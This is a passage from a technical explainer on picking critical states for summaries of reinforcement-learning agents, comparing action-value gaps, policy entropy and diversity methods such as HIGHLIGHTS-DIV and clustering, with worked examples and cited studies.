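Taylor and colleagues made the most direct comparison, though they tested advising, not summaries. In Pac-Man, students whose teacher used the variance or the absolute deviation did not differ significantly from students whose teacher used the best-worst gap with a well-chosen threshold. In StarCraft, variance did better than the best-worst gap when the teacher corrected only mistakes, but the difference was not significant. With 30 runs per condition in Pac-Man and 15 in StarCraft, the experiments could have missed a small difference. They also used at most seven actions.

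There is less evidence from summaries, and Huber and colleagues' user study included none made with the best-worst gap. Later work uses the name HIGHLIGHTS for both formulas. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses the best-second gap as its baseline, while *From Actions to Words* (2025) uses the best-worst gap. Results from such studies are not directly comparable unless the two measures agree for the agent in question.

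If an agent has a few distinct actions and has tried all of them often, the best-worst gap is adequate and the easiest to explain. With many actions, the best-mean gap looks like the better default. It shifts only slightly if one action's value is wrongly low, it distinguishes states with one safe action from states with one dangerous action, and it is in the same units as the reward. The best-second gap is mainly useful for finding moments when only one action will do, and it needs a set of actions without duplicates.

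Policy entropy is an alternative when Q-values are missing. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists the best-worst and best-mean gaps as ways to find critical states but uses entropy because it lacks Q-values.

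## What does policy entropy say about a state?

An entropy score needs only the probabilities that a policy gives to the available actions, so it can rank states even for an agent that has no Q-values. Huang and colleagues start from the idea that in a critical state a policy strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. Such a policy has low entropy, and they call a state critical if the entropy falls below a threshold *t*:

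$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s)) < t$$

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a state in which the policy brakes 90% of the time is critical (entropy 0.39), and a state in which it picks each of three actions equally often is not (entropy 1.10). A summary can also skip the threshold and show the states with the lowest entropy. The test works for discrete and continuous actions, and it treats the policy as a black box, using only its action probabilities in each state.

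Low entropy indicates high stakes only if the policy spreads its probability evenly across actions in low-stakes states. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a policy.

### Why the test needs maximum-entropy training

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* that the usual objective, maximising expected return, leads to a deterministic policy, at least when the agent can observe the full state. In state R from the last section, where three actions are worth 10, 9 and 9, the optimal agent takes the first action every time. It would do the same if the other two were worth 9.999 or −1,000. A deterministic policy has an entropy of 0 in every state, so the threshold test makes every state critical, and a ranking by entropy produces only ties. In state P (10, 10 and 0), however, any split between the two good actions is optimal, so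 the entropy can be anything from 0 to 0.69, depending on how training happened to go.

Real policies usually keep some randomness because agents have to explore while they learn. The amount of randomness need not depend on how much the choice of action matters. An agent that picks at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes its best action has an entropy of 0.17 in every state with three actions, whether it is on an open road or behind a braking car.

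Maximum-entropy training gives the agent a reason to be random in some places and not in others. The agent maximises the return plus a bonus for entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R_{t+1} + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|S_t))\big)\Big]$$

The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. Suppose α = 1 and count only the bonus from the current state. In R, always taking the best action gives 10 and no bonus, while choosing evenly gives an average of 9.33 plus a bonus of 1.10, or 10.43 in total, so some randomness is better. In a state U with one safe action and values of 10, 0 and 0, choosing evenly gives only 3.33 + 1.10 = 4.43, and the agent does much better by almost always taking the safe action. The trained policy therefore acts nearly at random where the choice has little effect on the return and almost always takes the best action where the effect is large.

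Huang and colleagues trained their agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy method that learns a policy and Q-values together, and report that the policies had meaningful critical states. They recommend their approach for policies trained this way, which excludes many of the agents for which entropy would be most convenient. For example, Admoni and colleagues' grid-world agents learned with PPO, so they have no Q-values, and PPO does not maximise the maximum-entropy objective. Designers often add an entropy bonus to PPO to keep the policy exploring, so the entropy of such a policy may still carry some information, but we can't assume that it tracks how much the choice of action matters.

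### From entropy to the action-value gap

Haarnoja and colleagues prove what the optimal policy looks like under the maximum-entropy objective. For a finite set of actions their result reads:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q(s,b)/\alpha\big)}$$

Each probability is proportional to exp(Q/α). The Q here is a "soft" Q-value, which adds the entropy bonuses the agent expects in later states to the rewards it expects. The denominator is the same for every action, so it disappears when we take logarithms and subtract the worst action from the best:

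$$\log \pi(a_{\text{best}}|s) - \log \pi(a_{\text{worst}}|s) = \frac{\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is the best-worst gap divided by the temperature. The same subtraction works for any two actions, so if we know the temperature of a fully trained maximum-entropy policy, we can compute any of the gaps in the last section from its action probabilities. For example, the best-mean gap is α times the difference between the highest and average log-probabilities.

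However, the recovered gap is only as accurate as the smallest probability. At temperature 1, the gap of 101.71 behind the braking car corresponds to a probability ratio of about 10⁻⁴⁴. A network that has almost never sampled an action is unlikely to have learned its probability that precisely.

Entropy reduces the policy's action probabilities to one number, which loses some of the information in them. The table uses temperature 1 and treats the values as soft Q-values.

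| State | Q-values | Probabilities | Entropy | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00002 | 0.69 | 10 |
| R | 10, 9, 9 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.98 | 1 |
| U | 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 0.001 | 10 |
| P with a worse mistake | 10, 10, −100 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 110 |

Entropy and the best-worst gap both rank P as more critical than R. But P and U have equal gaps and very different entropies. If the bad action in P becomes far worse, the gap rises from 10 to 110, but the entropy stays at 0.69 because the policy was already avoiding that action almost completely.

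The exponential of the entropy can be read as the effective number of actions the policy chooses among, which is 2.0 in P, 2.7 in R and 1.0 in U. A low-entropy summary therefore shows moments when the agent has few acceptable options. Entropy doesn't measure how bad the other options are, so a viewer who cares about the size of the possible loss will want an action-value gap instead.

Entropy also depends on the number of options, so copied actions can change it, as they can the best-second gap. Duplicating the safe action in U raises the entropy from 0.001 to 0.69, although the game has not changed.

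The ranking also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy of R drops to 0.001 because a difference of 1 is ten times the temperature. P stays at 0.69, so the order reverses and the less dangerous one looks critical. Multiplying all rewards by ten at a fixed temperature has the same effect. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the deterministic policy that ordinary training produces.

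### Entropy that comes from clipping

Huang and colleagues found the Q-value test more reliable in practice than the entropy test. They explain that a policy may learn to raise its entropy by exploiting features of the environment, such as action clipping.

A policy for continuous actions commonly outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws an action. Because the distribution is unbounded, a draw can exceed a physical limit, such as how far a steering wheel turns, and the environment then replaces the draw with the limit. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018) points out that training usually ignores this replacement.

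Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1 and the only safe action is to turn fully to one side, at 1. A policy with mean 5 and standard deviation 1 draws a number above 1 more than 99.99% of the time, so the car almost always turns fully. The entropy of this curve is 1.42. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum, and the result can be negative.) With mean 20 and standard deviation 4, the car behaves the same way, but the entropy is 2.81. A policy that steers uniformly at random within the limits has an entropy of 0.69. The entropy test would therefore rate the nearly certain full turn as less critical than random steering.

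He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how strong such effects can be in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*. They used PPO to train a simulated body with 80 muscles to walk, and 89% of its muscle commands came within 5% of a limit. When they removed all randomness from the policy, 84% were still near a limit, because 82% of the policy's means lay outside the permitted range.

They then replaced clipping with a smooth function that squashes any number into the range, and varied only the entropy bonus. When the bonus rewarded the entropy of the curve before squashing, 71% of commands were near a limit, compared with 30% without a bonus. When it rewarded the entropy of the squashed action, the share was 19%, since widening the curve beyond the limits no longer raises the bonus if all the extra draws land in the same narrow strip. Entropy scores for states should likewise be based on the actions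 that the agent executes.

These walking policies use one set of standard deviations for all states, and the entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its standard deviation. The policies' entropy before squashing is therefore the same in every state, so it can't be used to rank states for a summary.

SAC normally measures entropy after squashing, so it should be less prone to this problem, but Huang and colleagues still saw it with SAC. They don't report how often. Q-values avoid the problem because two draws that lead to the same executed action have the same consequences and so the same true value. Huang and colleagues used the Q-value test to choose the driving states in their main user study, so the study gives no direct evidence of how useful people find low-entropy states.

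### Entropy that comes from later states

The bonus for later states can weaken the link between entropy and reward even if the agent learns perfectly. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, agree with Huang and colleagues that critical states need precise, low-entropy behaviour, but argue that maximum-entropy training can steer an agent away from those states.

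In their toy example, the agent chooses an action between −1 and 1, and the temperature is 1. In the first state, a negative action leads to a promising state and any other action leads to a dead end. In the promising state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 give a reward of 1 and all others give −20. In the dead end, every action gives −1. An agent that maximises reward should go to the promising state and then choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

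Acting precisely restricts the agent to a tenth of the action range, so the policy's entropy is very low. Every action in the dead end has the same result, so the agent can collect the full entropy bonus there. Including the bonus, the promising state has a value of about −0.6 and the dead end about −0.3. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on the example, its policy's mean settled in the middle of the wrong half, whereas PPO found the right half.

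An exact maximum-entropy policy would enter the dead end a little more than half the time. Its entropy in the first state would be close to the maximum, so the entropy test would miss the one decision that determines whether the agent can earn anything. Huang and colleagues' Q-value test might miss it too, because SAC's Q-values include the entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues also trained separate networks to estimate the Q-values without the bonus, and those gave higher values to the correct half.

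The problem also occurs outside toy examples. SAC learned to fly a simulated quadrotor along a path under simplified physics but failed every time under more realistic physics, where PPO succeeded. The maximum-entropy training that makes entropy informative may therefore not work for tasks that demand precision throughout. Lowering the temperature helps the agent but makes the policy nearly deterministic again, so every state looks critical.

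### High entropy as the sign of a critical state

Recent work on language-model agents and robots does the opposite, treating a state as critical when entropy is high or sampled actions differ. Shen and colleagues reason that a model that gives similar probabilities to several candidate actions faces a difficult decision, much as a person hesitates over a choice with serious consequences. This is similar to Clouse's rule for when a learner should ask for help.

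Their agent's actions are pieces of text, such as search queries, so there are too many to list. To estimate the policy's entropy in a state, they sample several actions, divide the negative logarithm of each action's probability by the length of its text, and average the results. They compare this estimate with the measured criticality of the 294 states from the last section.

Highly critical states had higher entropy than the rest (p = 0.002, Cliff's δ = 0.42). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen highly critical state has higher entropy than a randomly chosen less critical one about 71% of the time, so entropy is a useful but noisy signal.

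Shen and colleagues used entropy to decide where to branch off new attempts during training, and updated the model only on the actions from those states. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 57.0 under the standard method to 58.4, while the number of actions used for updates fell from 80.9 to 32.0 per question. Branching at random states instead lowered the score to 56.2, so the entropy estimate contributed to the gain.

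*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly measures disagreement among the actions sampled from robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of movements. In each state, it samples 32 candidate sequences and computes the variance of the network's internal representations of them, averaged over the coordinates. The candidates are nearly identical when the arm moves through free space and diverge just before it grasps an object.

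They checked the measure in 500 states from a simulated kitchen. From each state they restarted the simulator, tried each candidate, and estimated how often the robot then completed the task. They defined a state's true criticality as the best candidate's success rate minus the average over the candidates. Its rank correlation with their variance measure was 0.49, which is clearly above chance but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks.

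The group then trained a program to choose among candidate movements, giving more weight to states with high disagreement. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 71.9% of 96 attempts, compared with 65.6% when all states had equal weight and 58.3% without the program. The gain over equal weighting is six attempts, so the evidence from the real robot is weak, though simulation results showed the same trend.

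Park and colleagues' benchmark has the same form as Huang and colleagues' best-mean gap, but it tends to be high when disagreement is high, while the gap tends to be high when entropy is low. This is because Huang and colleagues average over every possible steering angle, including those the policy would never choose, while Park and colleagues average over the policy's own samples. If all the samples are the same good movement, Park and colleagues' criticality is zero, even if another movement would be disastrous.

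Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves that this is no accident. Li calls a state a critical fork if the variance of its Q-values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, exceeds a threshold. (This is the policy-weighted variance from the last section.) For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance can never be larger than the dispersion of the policy:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)\big)^2 \;\le\; 1 - \sum_a \pi(a|s)^2$$

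The right-hand side is the probability that two independent draws from the policy give different actions, so it is zero when the policy always picks the same action. A state without dispersion therefore cannot be a critical fork in Li's sense, and a program can rule it out from the action probabilities without running the agent further.

High dispersion doesn't imply that the Q-values vary. A language model may spread its probability over several wordings of the same sentence, which gives a large dispersion even though the variance of the Q-values is zero. Li therefore uses dispersion only to screen states and relies on further runs or a learned value estimate to confirm them. The paper has proofs but no experiments. Its inequality still shows that part of the correlation in Shen and colleagues' data follows from how they define criticality. Like Li, they measure how much the reward varies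 when the policy resamples its own action, and resampling can't change the reward if the policy has only one action to sample.

### The cost of a mistake and the chance of one

The two readings conflict because a policy can spread its probability either because the options are equally good or because the agent hasn't learned which one is better. Entropy is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to separate how much reward a mistake would lose from how likely a mistake is. Suppose a state has two actions, and the rewards run from 0 to 1.

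| Situation | Cost of the worse action | Chance of taking it | Entropy | Policy-weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes, agent has learned to brake | 1 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.0099 |
| Car ahead brakes, agent has not learned what to do | 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Open road, agent nearly always holds speed | 0.02 | 1% | 0.06 | 0.000004 |
| Open road, agent varies its speed freely | 0.02 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.0001 |

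Entropy depends only on the probabilities the policy gives to each action, while the best-worst gap measures how much the choice of action matters. A summary of low-entropy states would include open road where the agent habitually drives at one speed, and a summary of high-entropy states would include open road where its speed varies. Neither is worth a viewer's time, because the choice of speed matters little there.

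Maximum-entropy training removes this ambiguity by making mistakes less likely the more they lower the return. At a temperature of about 0.22, the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that lowers the return by 1, and about a 48% chance of making one that lowers it by 0.02. A fully trained agent will therefore brake reliably and vary its speed freely, so low entropy correctly identifies the braking. Language models and robots that learned from human demonstrations lack this relationship, so all four situations can occur. Researchers who want to improve these agents are looking for the car that has not learned to brake, because training can change the outcome there. That situation has high entropy and by far the largest policy-weighted variance.

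Neither policy-weighted variance nor entropy is enough on its own to describe a state. An even choice between two actions whose values differ by 0.2 has a variance of 0.01, almost the same as a 1% chance of an error that lowers the value by 1. Their entropies, 0.69 and 0.06, distinguish the two cases. Li proves that with two actions, the variance and the entropy together determine the difference in value and the probability of the less likely action.

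Even together, entropy and variance can't show whether the less likely action is the mistake. If the agent behind the braking car took the wrong action 99% of the time, its entropy would still be 0.06 and the variance 0.0099, as in the first row. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that when the model is confidently wrong, their method does not explore alternatives and does worse than the standard one. They think this is why the gains are smaller with weaker models (0.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 2.2 points with 7 billion). A policy summary has an advantage here because a person watching the clip can see that the car fails to brake, but only if the summary includes that state, and a high-entropy criterion would leave it out.

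Sampling can also cause the measure to miss a rare but catastrophic mistake. With 32 samples, as in Park and colleagues' method, an action that the policy takes 1% of the time has about a 72% chance of never appearing.

Other evidence from language-model agents supports the view that errors are more likely when entropy is high. In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), annotators marked the passages that caused an agent's failures on computer-terminal tasks, and 72% of them were above the 80th percentile of entropy for their run, compared with 20% of randomly chosen passages. *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) reports that 79% of the steps at which an agent changed course had above-average entropy. The 72% and 79% figures cover only steps already known to matter, so they don't show how many high-entropy steps are harmless. By definition, a fifth of every run is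 above the 80th percentile, even if the run contains no errors.

*ExpSeek* (2026) tested whether entropy separates correct from incorrect steps by agents that browse the web. For steps on the way to an answer, an incorrect step had higher entropy than a correct one 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For the answers themselves, the figure was 72%. *ExpSeek* attributes the weak signal to exploration, since an agent with several good pages to try next has high entropy even though none of them would be a mistake.

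Some work on language models also uses the low-entropy reading. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) interprets sudden drops in entropy as the points at which a model stops reconsidering and commits to a path. Since a peak in entropy marks a choice that is still open, a person who wants to understand one decision may need to look at both the peak and the drop.

Researchers can measure an action's effect directly instead of interpreting entropy. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call software tools over several turns. In one task, the agent has to wait for a tool that is unavailable at first. In an early test, the agent's response before the tool appeared was always a clean refusal without a tool call, yet the reward was sometimes 0 and sometimes 1. All the variation came from what happened later. Mixed outcomes therefore don't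 prove that a state is critical, and neither does high entropy.

Their solution is to sample several actions in the same state, hold each one fixed and replay what follows several times. The differences between the actions' average rewards measure how much the choice matters, and the variation in reward for the same action is noise from later events. Karino and colleagues used the same split to derive their variance score. In the task with the missing tool, the variance due to the action was 0.027 for the response after the tool appeared and 0.010 for the one before. Training only the later response raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, while training only the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. In a second task, where the agent lacked a piece of information, the method selected the earlier response, and training there gained about 4 points, compared with 1 point for the alternative. Unlike entropy,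 the method requires many additional runs for every state.

A summary can score how bad a mistake would be separately from how likely it is. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines "riskiness" as the gap between the best and worst action values and treats the agent's "confidence" as a separate dimension. The later toolkit *IxDRL* (2023) computes confidence from how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, and uses it to find moments when the agent should ask a person for guidance. A viewer deciding whether to rely on an agent needs clips with high riskiness, but low-confidence clips are more useful to an engineer deciding what to train next.

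The separation requires Q-values. The 2022 experiments used an agent that learned only a policy, so the researchers computed riskiness from the difference between the two highest action probabilities. They note that the result will usually be close to confidence. In state P, where the two best actions have equal probability, this version gives the lowest possible riskiness, −1, even though the third action is a serious mistake.

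## How is a summary kept from repeating one situation?

The top-ranked states are often near copies of one another, whichever score is used. Huang and colleagues note this about their critical states, and Amir and Amir expect it in any task whose most important situations are alike. One cause is that the same danger recurs. The interval in HIGHLIGHTS stops two clips from showing the same encounter with a ghost, but Pac-Man can meet a ghost in any of the 50 simulated games. Another cause is that states where a mistake loses the most rank highest. In the driving example, the penalty for a collision is 100, so every state in which one wrong action causes an immediate crash has a best-worst gap of about 100. If the penalty for missing an exit is 20, the summary can't include an exit until it has used every near-collision in the recording.

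*Know your Trajectory* shows how uniform a summary can be. It ranks whole episodes by the average importance of their states, in a task where an agent has at most 1,000 steps to land a simulated spacecraft. With the best-worst gap as the score, the top five episodes averaged exactly 1,000 steps, so all five ran out of time. When the researchers multiplied the gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five averaged 319 steps and were all successful landings. The recordings contained both kinds of episode, but each top five included only one.

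### The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rule

Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, fills the summary in the same way as HIGHLIGHTS. Once the summary is full, it handles each new state in two steps:

1. Find the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one.
2. If the new state has a higher importance score than that state, replace that state's clip. Otherwise discard the new state.

HIGHLIGHTS compares a new state with the lowest score in the summary, wherever that score comes from. Under the new rule a power pill competes only with the state most like it. Here are the five states from the earlier example again, with room for two clips:

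| State | Score | Situation | Most similar in summary | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Power pill | – | 3 (pill) |
| 2 | 8 | Ghost near | – | 3 (pill), 8 (ghost) |
| 3 | 5 | Power pill | 3 (pill) | 5 (pill), 8 (ghost) |
| 4 | 9 | Ghost near | 8 (ghost) | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) |
| 5 | 8.5 | Ghost near | 9 (ghost) | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) |

The final summary contains one power pill and one ghost encounter, whereas the HIGHLIGHTS summary contained two ghost encounters. This variety lowers the total score from 17.5 to 14. In Amir and Amir's user study, the change helped people with the hardest comparison between agents. The highest-scoring state considered always stays in the summary, because it scores higher than the state it most resembles and no later state can score higher than it.

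The rule's weakness is that it compares a new state with its nearest match even when the two have nothing in common. Suppose the summary first fills with two ghost encounters scoring 8 and 9. When a power pill scoring 5 arrives, its nearest match is one of those encounters, so the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects every later pill scoring below 8, and the summary is as repetitive as one from HIGHLIGHTS.

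The first entries therefore matter a great deal. With Amir and Amir's settings, they are states 1, 51, 101, 151 and 201 of the first game (if it lasts that long), whatever their scores. HIGHLIGHTS soon replaces the weak ones, but in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV a new state can replace only the entry it most resembles, and only if it scores higher, so playing 50 games doesn't fix a poor initial set.

A summary can also lose variety gradually, through a series of replacements. Suppose a single number describes each state, with power pills at 0 and ghost encounters at 10, and the summary holds one of each, with scores of 5 and 9. New states then arrive at positions 4, 6 and 7.5, with scores of 6, 7 and 8. Each new state is closer to the lower-scoring state in the summary than to the ghost encounter, and it replaces that state because it scores higher. The summary ends with states at 7.5 and 10 and no longer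 includes a power pill.

### Selecting from a recording

Both problems arise because the algorithm judges states in the order in which they occur. Huber and colleagues instead recorded 10,000 steps of each of their Atari Pac-Man agents, about 22 minutes of video, and selected clips afterwards. They had practical reasons too: their networks were slow to run, and a fixed recording makes an experiment easier to reproduce. The procedure is:

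1. Sort the recorded states by importance, highest first.
2. Go down the list and measure the distance from each state to every state already in the summary, including the surrounding states in each clip.
3. Add the state if none of these distances is below a cut-off, and stop when the summary has five clips.

To set the cut-off, Huber and colleagues drew 1,000 random states from the recording, measured the distance between each of the roughly 500,000 pairs, and took the 3rd percentile. Two states therefore count as too similar if they are closer together than 97% of random pairs. They chose 3% by looking at samples, and saw no obvious duplicates for any agent at that setting.

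In the five-state example, this procedure selects the ghost state scoring 9, skips the ghost states scoring 8.5 and 8, and selects the pill state scoring 5. It makes the same choice whatever order the states occurred in, provided the cut-off is wide enough to cover all three ghost states.

A percentile cut-off adjusts to the scale of the distances, but it can fail when much of the recording looks the same. If a car stands in traffic for a fifth of the recording, 4% of random pairs (0.2 × 0.2) show the same view twice. The 3rd percentile is then close to zero, so the cut-off removes little more than exact copies.

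Huang and colleagues used clusters instead of a cut-off. They took the 1,000 most critical states of each 10,000-step driving run and divided them into ten clusters with k-means++. This standard algorithm starts from well-separated centres, then repeatedly assigns each state to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its cluster until little changes. The summary shows the most critical state from each cluster.

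Keeping only the top 10% guarantees that every state in the summary is fairly critical, which HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't do, but it also limits how varied the summary can be. If we keep the top three of the five example states, all three are ghost encounters, so a summary built from two clusters shows two ghost encounters. If we keep the top four, the pill state scoring 5 gets its own cluster.

| Method | Summary, original order | Summary if the ghosts scoring 8 and 9 come first |
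|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) | 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) | 8 or 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) |
| Sorted list with cut-off | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) |
| Two clusters from the top three | 8 or 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) | 8 or 8.5 (ghost), 9 (ghost) |
| Two clusters from the top four | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) | 5 (pill), 9 (ghost) |

The number of clusters is also a guess. Ten clusters produce ten states however many kinds of critical situation a policy has. If it has four, some of the states will be near copies, and if it has forty, most kinds will be missing. The toolkit *IxDRL* grouped recorded stretches of Breakout play in a similar way. Fourteen groups scored best on its measure of cluster quality, but the researchers used five to better balance the number of groups against their sizes. One of the five contained a recurring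 failure in which the agent, with few bricks left, lost a life each time the ball came off the right side near the bottom.

For a recording of moderate length, the sorted list looks like the best default. It doesn't depend on the order of events, and its one setting is easy to check by watching the clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV still makes sense when the recording would be too large to store.

### What counts as similar

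All three methods need a distance between states, and the choice of distance determines what counts as a repeat. For states described by a list of numbers, Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If a designer chooses the features, such as the distance to the nearest ghost, two encounters in opposite corners of the maze can count as the same situation, which is usually what a viewer would want. But differences in anything the designer left out don't affect the distance, even when they matter.

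The distance between two states also depends on the units of their features. Suppose car A drives at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind another car. Car B drives at the same speed with a gap of 30 metres, and car C drives at 80 km/h with the same gap as A. With speed in km/h and gaps in metres, A is closer to B (a distance of 10) than to C (20). With speed in metres per second, the distance from A to C falls to 5.6, so A is closer to C. Dividing each feature by its typical spread removes this dependence on units.

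Huber and colleagues' agents had no such features, so they used Euclidean distance on the raw input, four greyscale images of 84 × 84 pixels. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) also used Euclidean distance for Atari Pac-Man. Pixel distance depends on how much of the picture changes, regardless of what the change means. Suppose a dot covers 2 pixels and a ghost 20, all equally bright. Two frames that differ by 100 eaten dots are √200, or about 14, apart. Two frames that differ only in the ghost's position are √40, or about 6, apart, even if the ghost is beside Pac-Man in one and far away in the other. A summary method that uses pixel distance may therefore include the same kind of ghost encounter twice, once early and once late in a game, and reject a safe moment as a copy of a dangerous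 one.

Huang and colleagues measured the distance between states using the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, from which the network computes its action probabilities. States with similar outputs lead to similar actions, so the clusters tend to separate different responses. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) found a similar pattern by clustering a Mountain Car policy's internal representations. One cluster contained states where the car accelerated right to climb the hill, and another contained states where it switched direction.

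Clustering states by learned features can hide the agent's errors. If a driving network represents a crossing with a pedestrian in almost the same way as an empty one, both fall into one cluster and the summary shows only one of them. The viewer then can't see that the car handles them alike, which is the kind of error a summary should reveal.

A different problem with distances on features or pixels is that they ignore what the agent did. Pac-Man may escape in one encounter and run into the ghost in another that looks almost the same. The selection keeps only the encounter with the larger action-value gap, so it may drop the failure as a duplicate. A simple fix would be to count two states as repeats only if the agent also took the same action in both.

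Comparing descriptions in words can reveal differences that comparing pixels does not. *CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023) turns game states into short sentences, converts these into vectors with a language model and clusters the vectors. The summary takes one typical sentence from each cluster, plus any sentence whose similarity to the typical one is below 0.6. This reduced an episode of a grid game from 145 sentences to 11. "The door is open" and "The door is closed" differ by one word but landed in separate clusters, far apart on a two-dimensional map of the vectors.

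The same method also produced a new kind of repetition. For the strategy game StarCraft II, Mathes and colleagues added the time of each event to its sentence. As a result, identical moves made early and late in an episode fell into different clusters, and the summary could include both.

A summary can limit repetition without a distance measure, but the protection is weaker. *I Don't Think So*, which compares two agents by showing states where they choose different actions, limits how many states two clips may share (3 of 10 in the game Frogger, 5 of 20 in a driving task) and bars clips with the same first or last state. These rules remove overlapping clips, but they can admit two similar encounters from different games, which may have no state in common.

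### Variety without importance

*REACT* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2024) computes diversity over whole episodes, as Amir and Amir had suggested, and does not use importance at all. It changes the agent's starting state, lets the policy play from there, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for starting states that produce a varied set of episodes. An episode's score depends mainly on its distance to the nearest other episode in the set.

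To compare two episodes, REACT measures the distance from each of the agent's positions in either episode to the nearest position in the other, then averages these distances. It divides the average by the largest distance possible, which is 14.1 in a grid of 11 × 11 cells. Two parallel paths one cell apart therefore score 0.07, and an exact copy scores 0. The rest of the score is higher when an episode differs from the others in how much of the grid it covers and in how probable its actions were under the policy.

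Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on an agent that had just learned to reach a goal from one fixed starting point. From random starting points, the agent mostly succeeded with high returns. The ten episodes REACT selected had a wider range of returns, and in some the agent failed to reach the goal. For a simulated robot arm, episodes from random starts showed no useful difference in return between policies trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. In REACT's episodes, returns varied more and had a lower median as training went on. The evaluation used returns and path lengths and did not test whether people learn more from such a set.

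The approach seems to suit partly trained agents best. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) report that the score was most informative for policies early in training when the task had continuous actions. For mature policies, optimising directly for how faithfully the episodes represented the policy worked better. Leaving out importance also allows a varied set to consist largely of harmless situations, such as driving on an open road at ten different speeds.

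A summary can also cover more situations by using text instead of clips. Admoni and colleagues gave a language model text descriptions of 50 episodes and had it summarize the patterns. Such a summary may describe things the agent doesn't do, so six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the results. The points in the summaries scored 0.82 on average, with a full match counted as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

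Every method that increases variety also distorts frequency. If a cluster of 400 near-collisions and a cluster of 3 each get one clip, a viewer may take a rare event for a common one. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the agent is to meet each situation. This is easy with clustering, since each cluster's size is already known and could appear beside its clip. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also uses frequencies. It clusters states by predefined properties, keeps the most common combinations of properties until they make up a chosen share of the cluster, and describes the cluster by the properties those combinations have in common.

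## Why do these scores favour high-stakes states, and which dangerous states do they miss?

Methods that limit repetition mostly choose among states that already have high importance scores, so even a varied summary seldom includes a dangerous state with a low score.

The best-worst gap has an exact meaning, which explains both what it finds and what it misses. Both Q-values assume that the agent's policy takes over after the first action, so subtracting them compares two futures that differ only in that action:

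$$I(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s, a_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s, a_{\text{worst}}]$$

The gap is the expected cost of taking the worst action once, instead of the best, and then following the policy again.

### The cost of one wrong action

In the driving example, the gap is 1 on the open road, because the policy goes back to cruising after a second of braking. Behind the braking car, the gap is 101.71, because no later action can undo a collision. A competent policy can recover from most single mistakes with little loss in return, so the highest scores go to the few states where it can't.

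A missed gain and a loss of the same size produce the same action-value gap. Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost that he can eat for 200 points, and the ghost will escape unless he eats it now. The gap is 200. In another state, a dangerous ghost is next to him, only one move saves him, and he can expect to earn another 200 points if he survives. The gap is again 200. Amir and Amir count as important both states where Pac-Man is very close to ghosts and states where he could eat a power pill or a ghost. Both help a viewer judge the agent's skill, but a high score doesn't necessarily indicate danger.

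An opportunity scores low if the agent can still take it later. If Pac-Man could eat the 200-point ghost just as well one step later, waiting would reduce the discounted return by only 20 points at γ = 0.9.

Dangerous states can also score low. Under the scoring that Amir and Amir describe, Pac-Man loses no points when a ghost catches him, only the chance to earn more. If 20 steps remain before the time limit and only small dots are in reach, he can eat about five more, so being caught forfeits about 50 points, a quarter of the value of an edible ghost. A weak agent also forfeits less than a strong one in the same encounter, because it would have earned fewer points afterwards.

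### How often a state occurs

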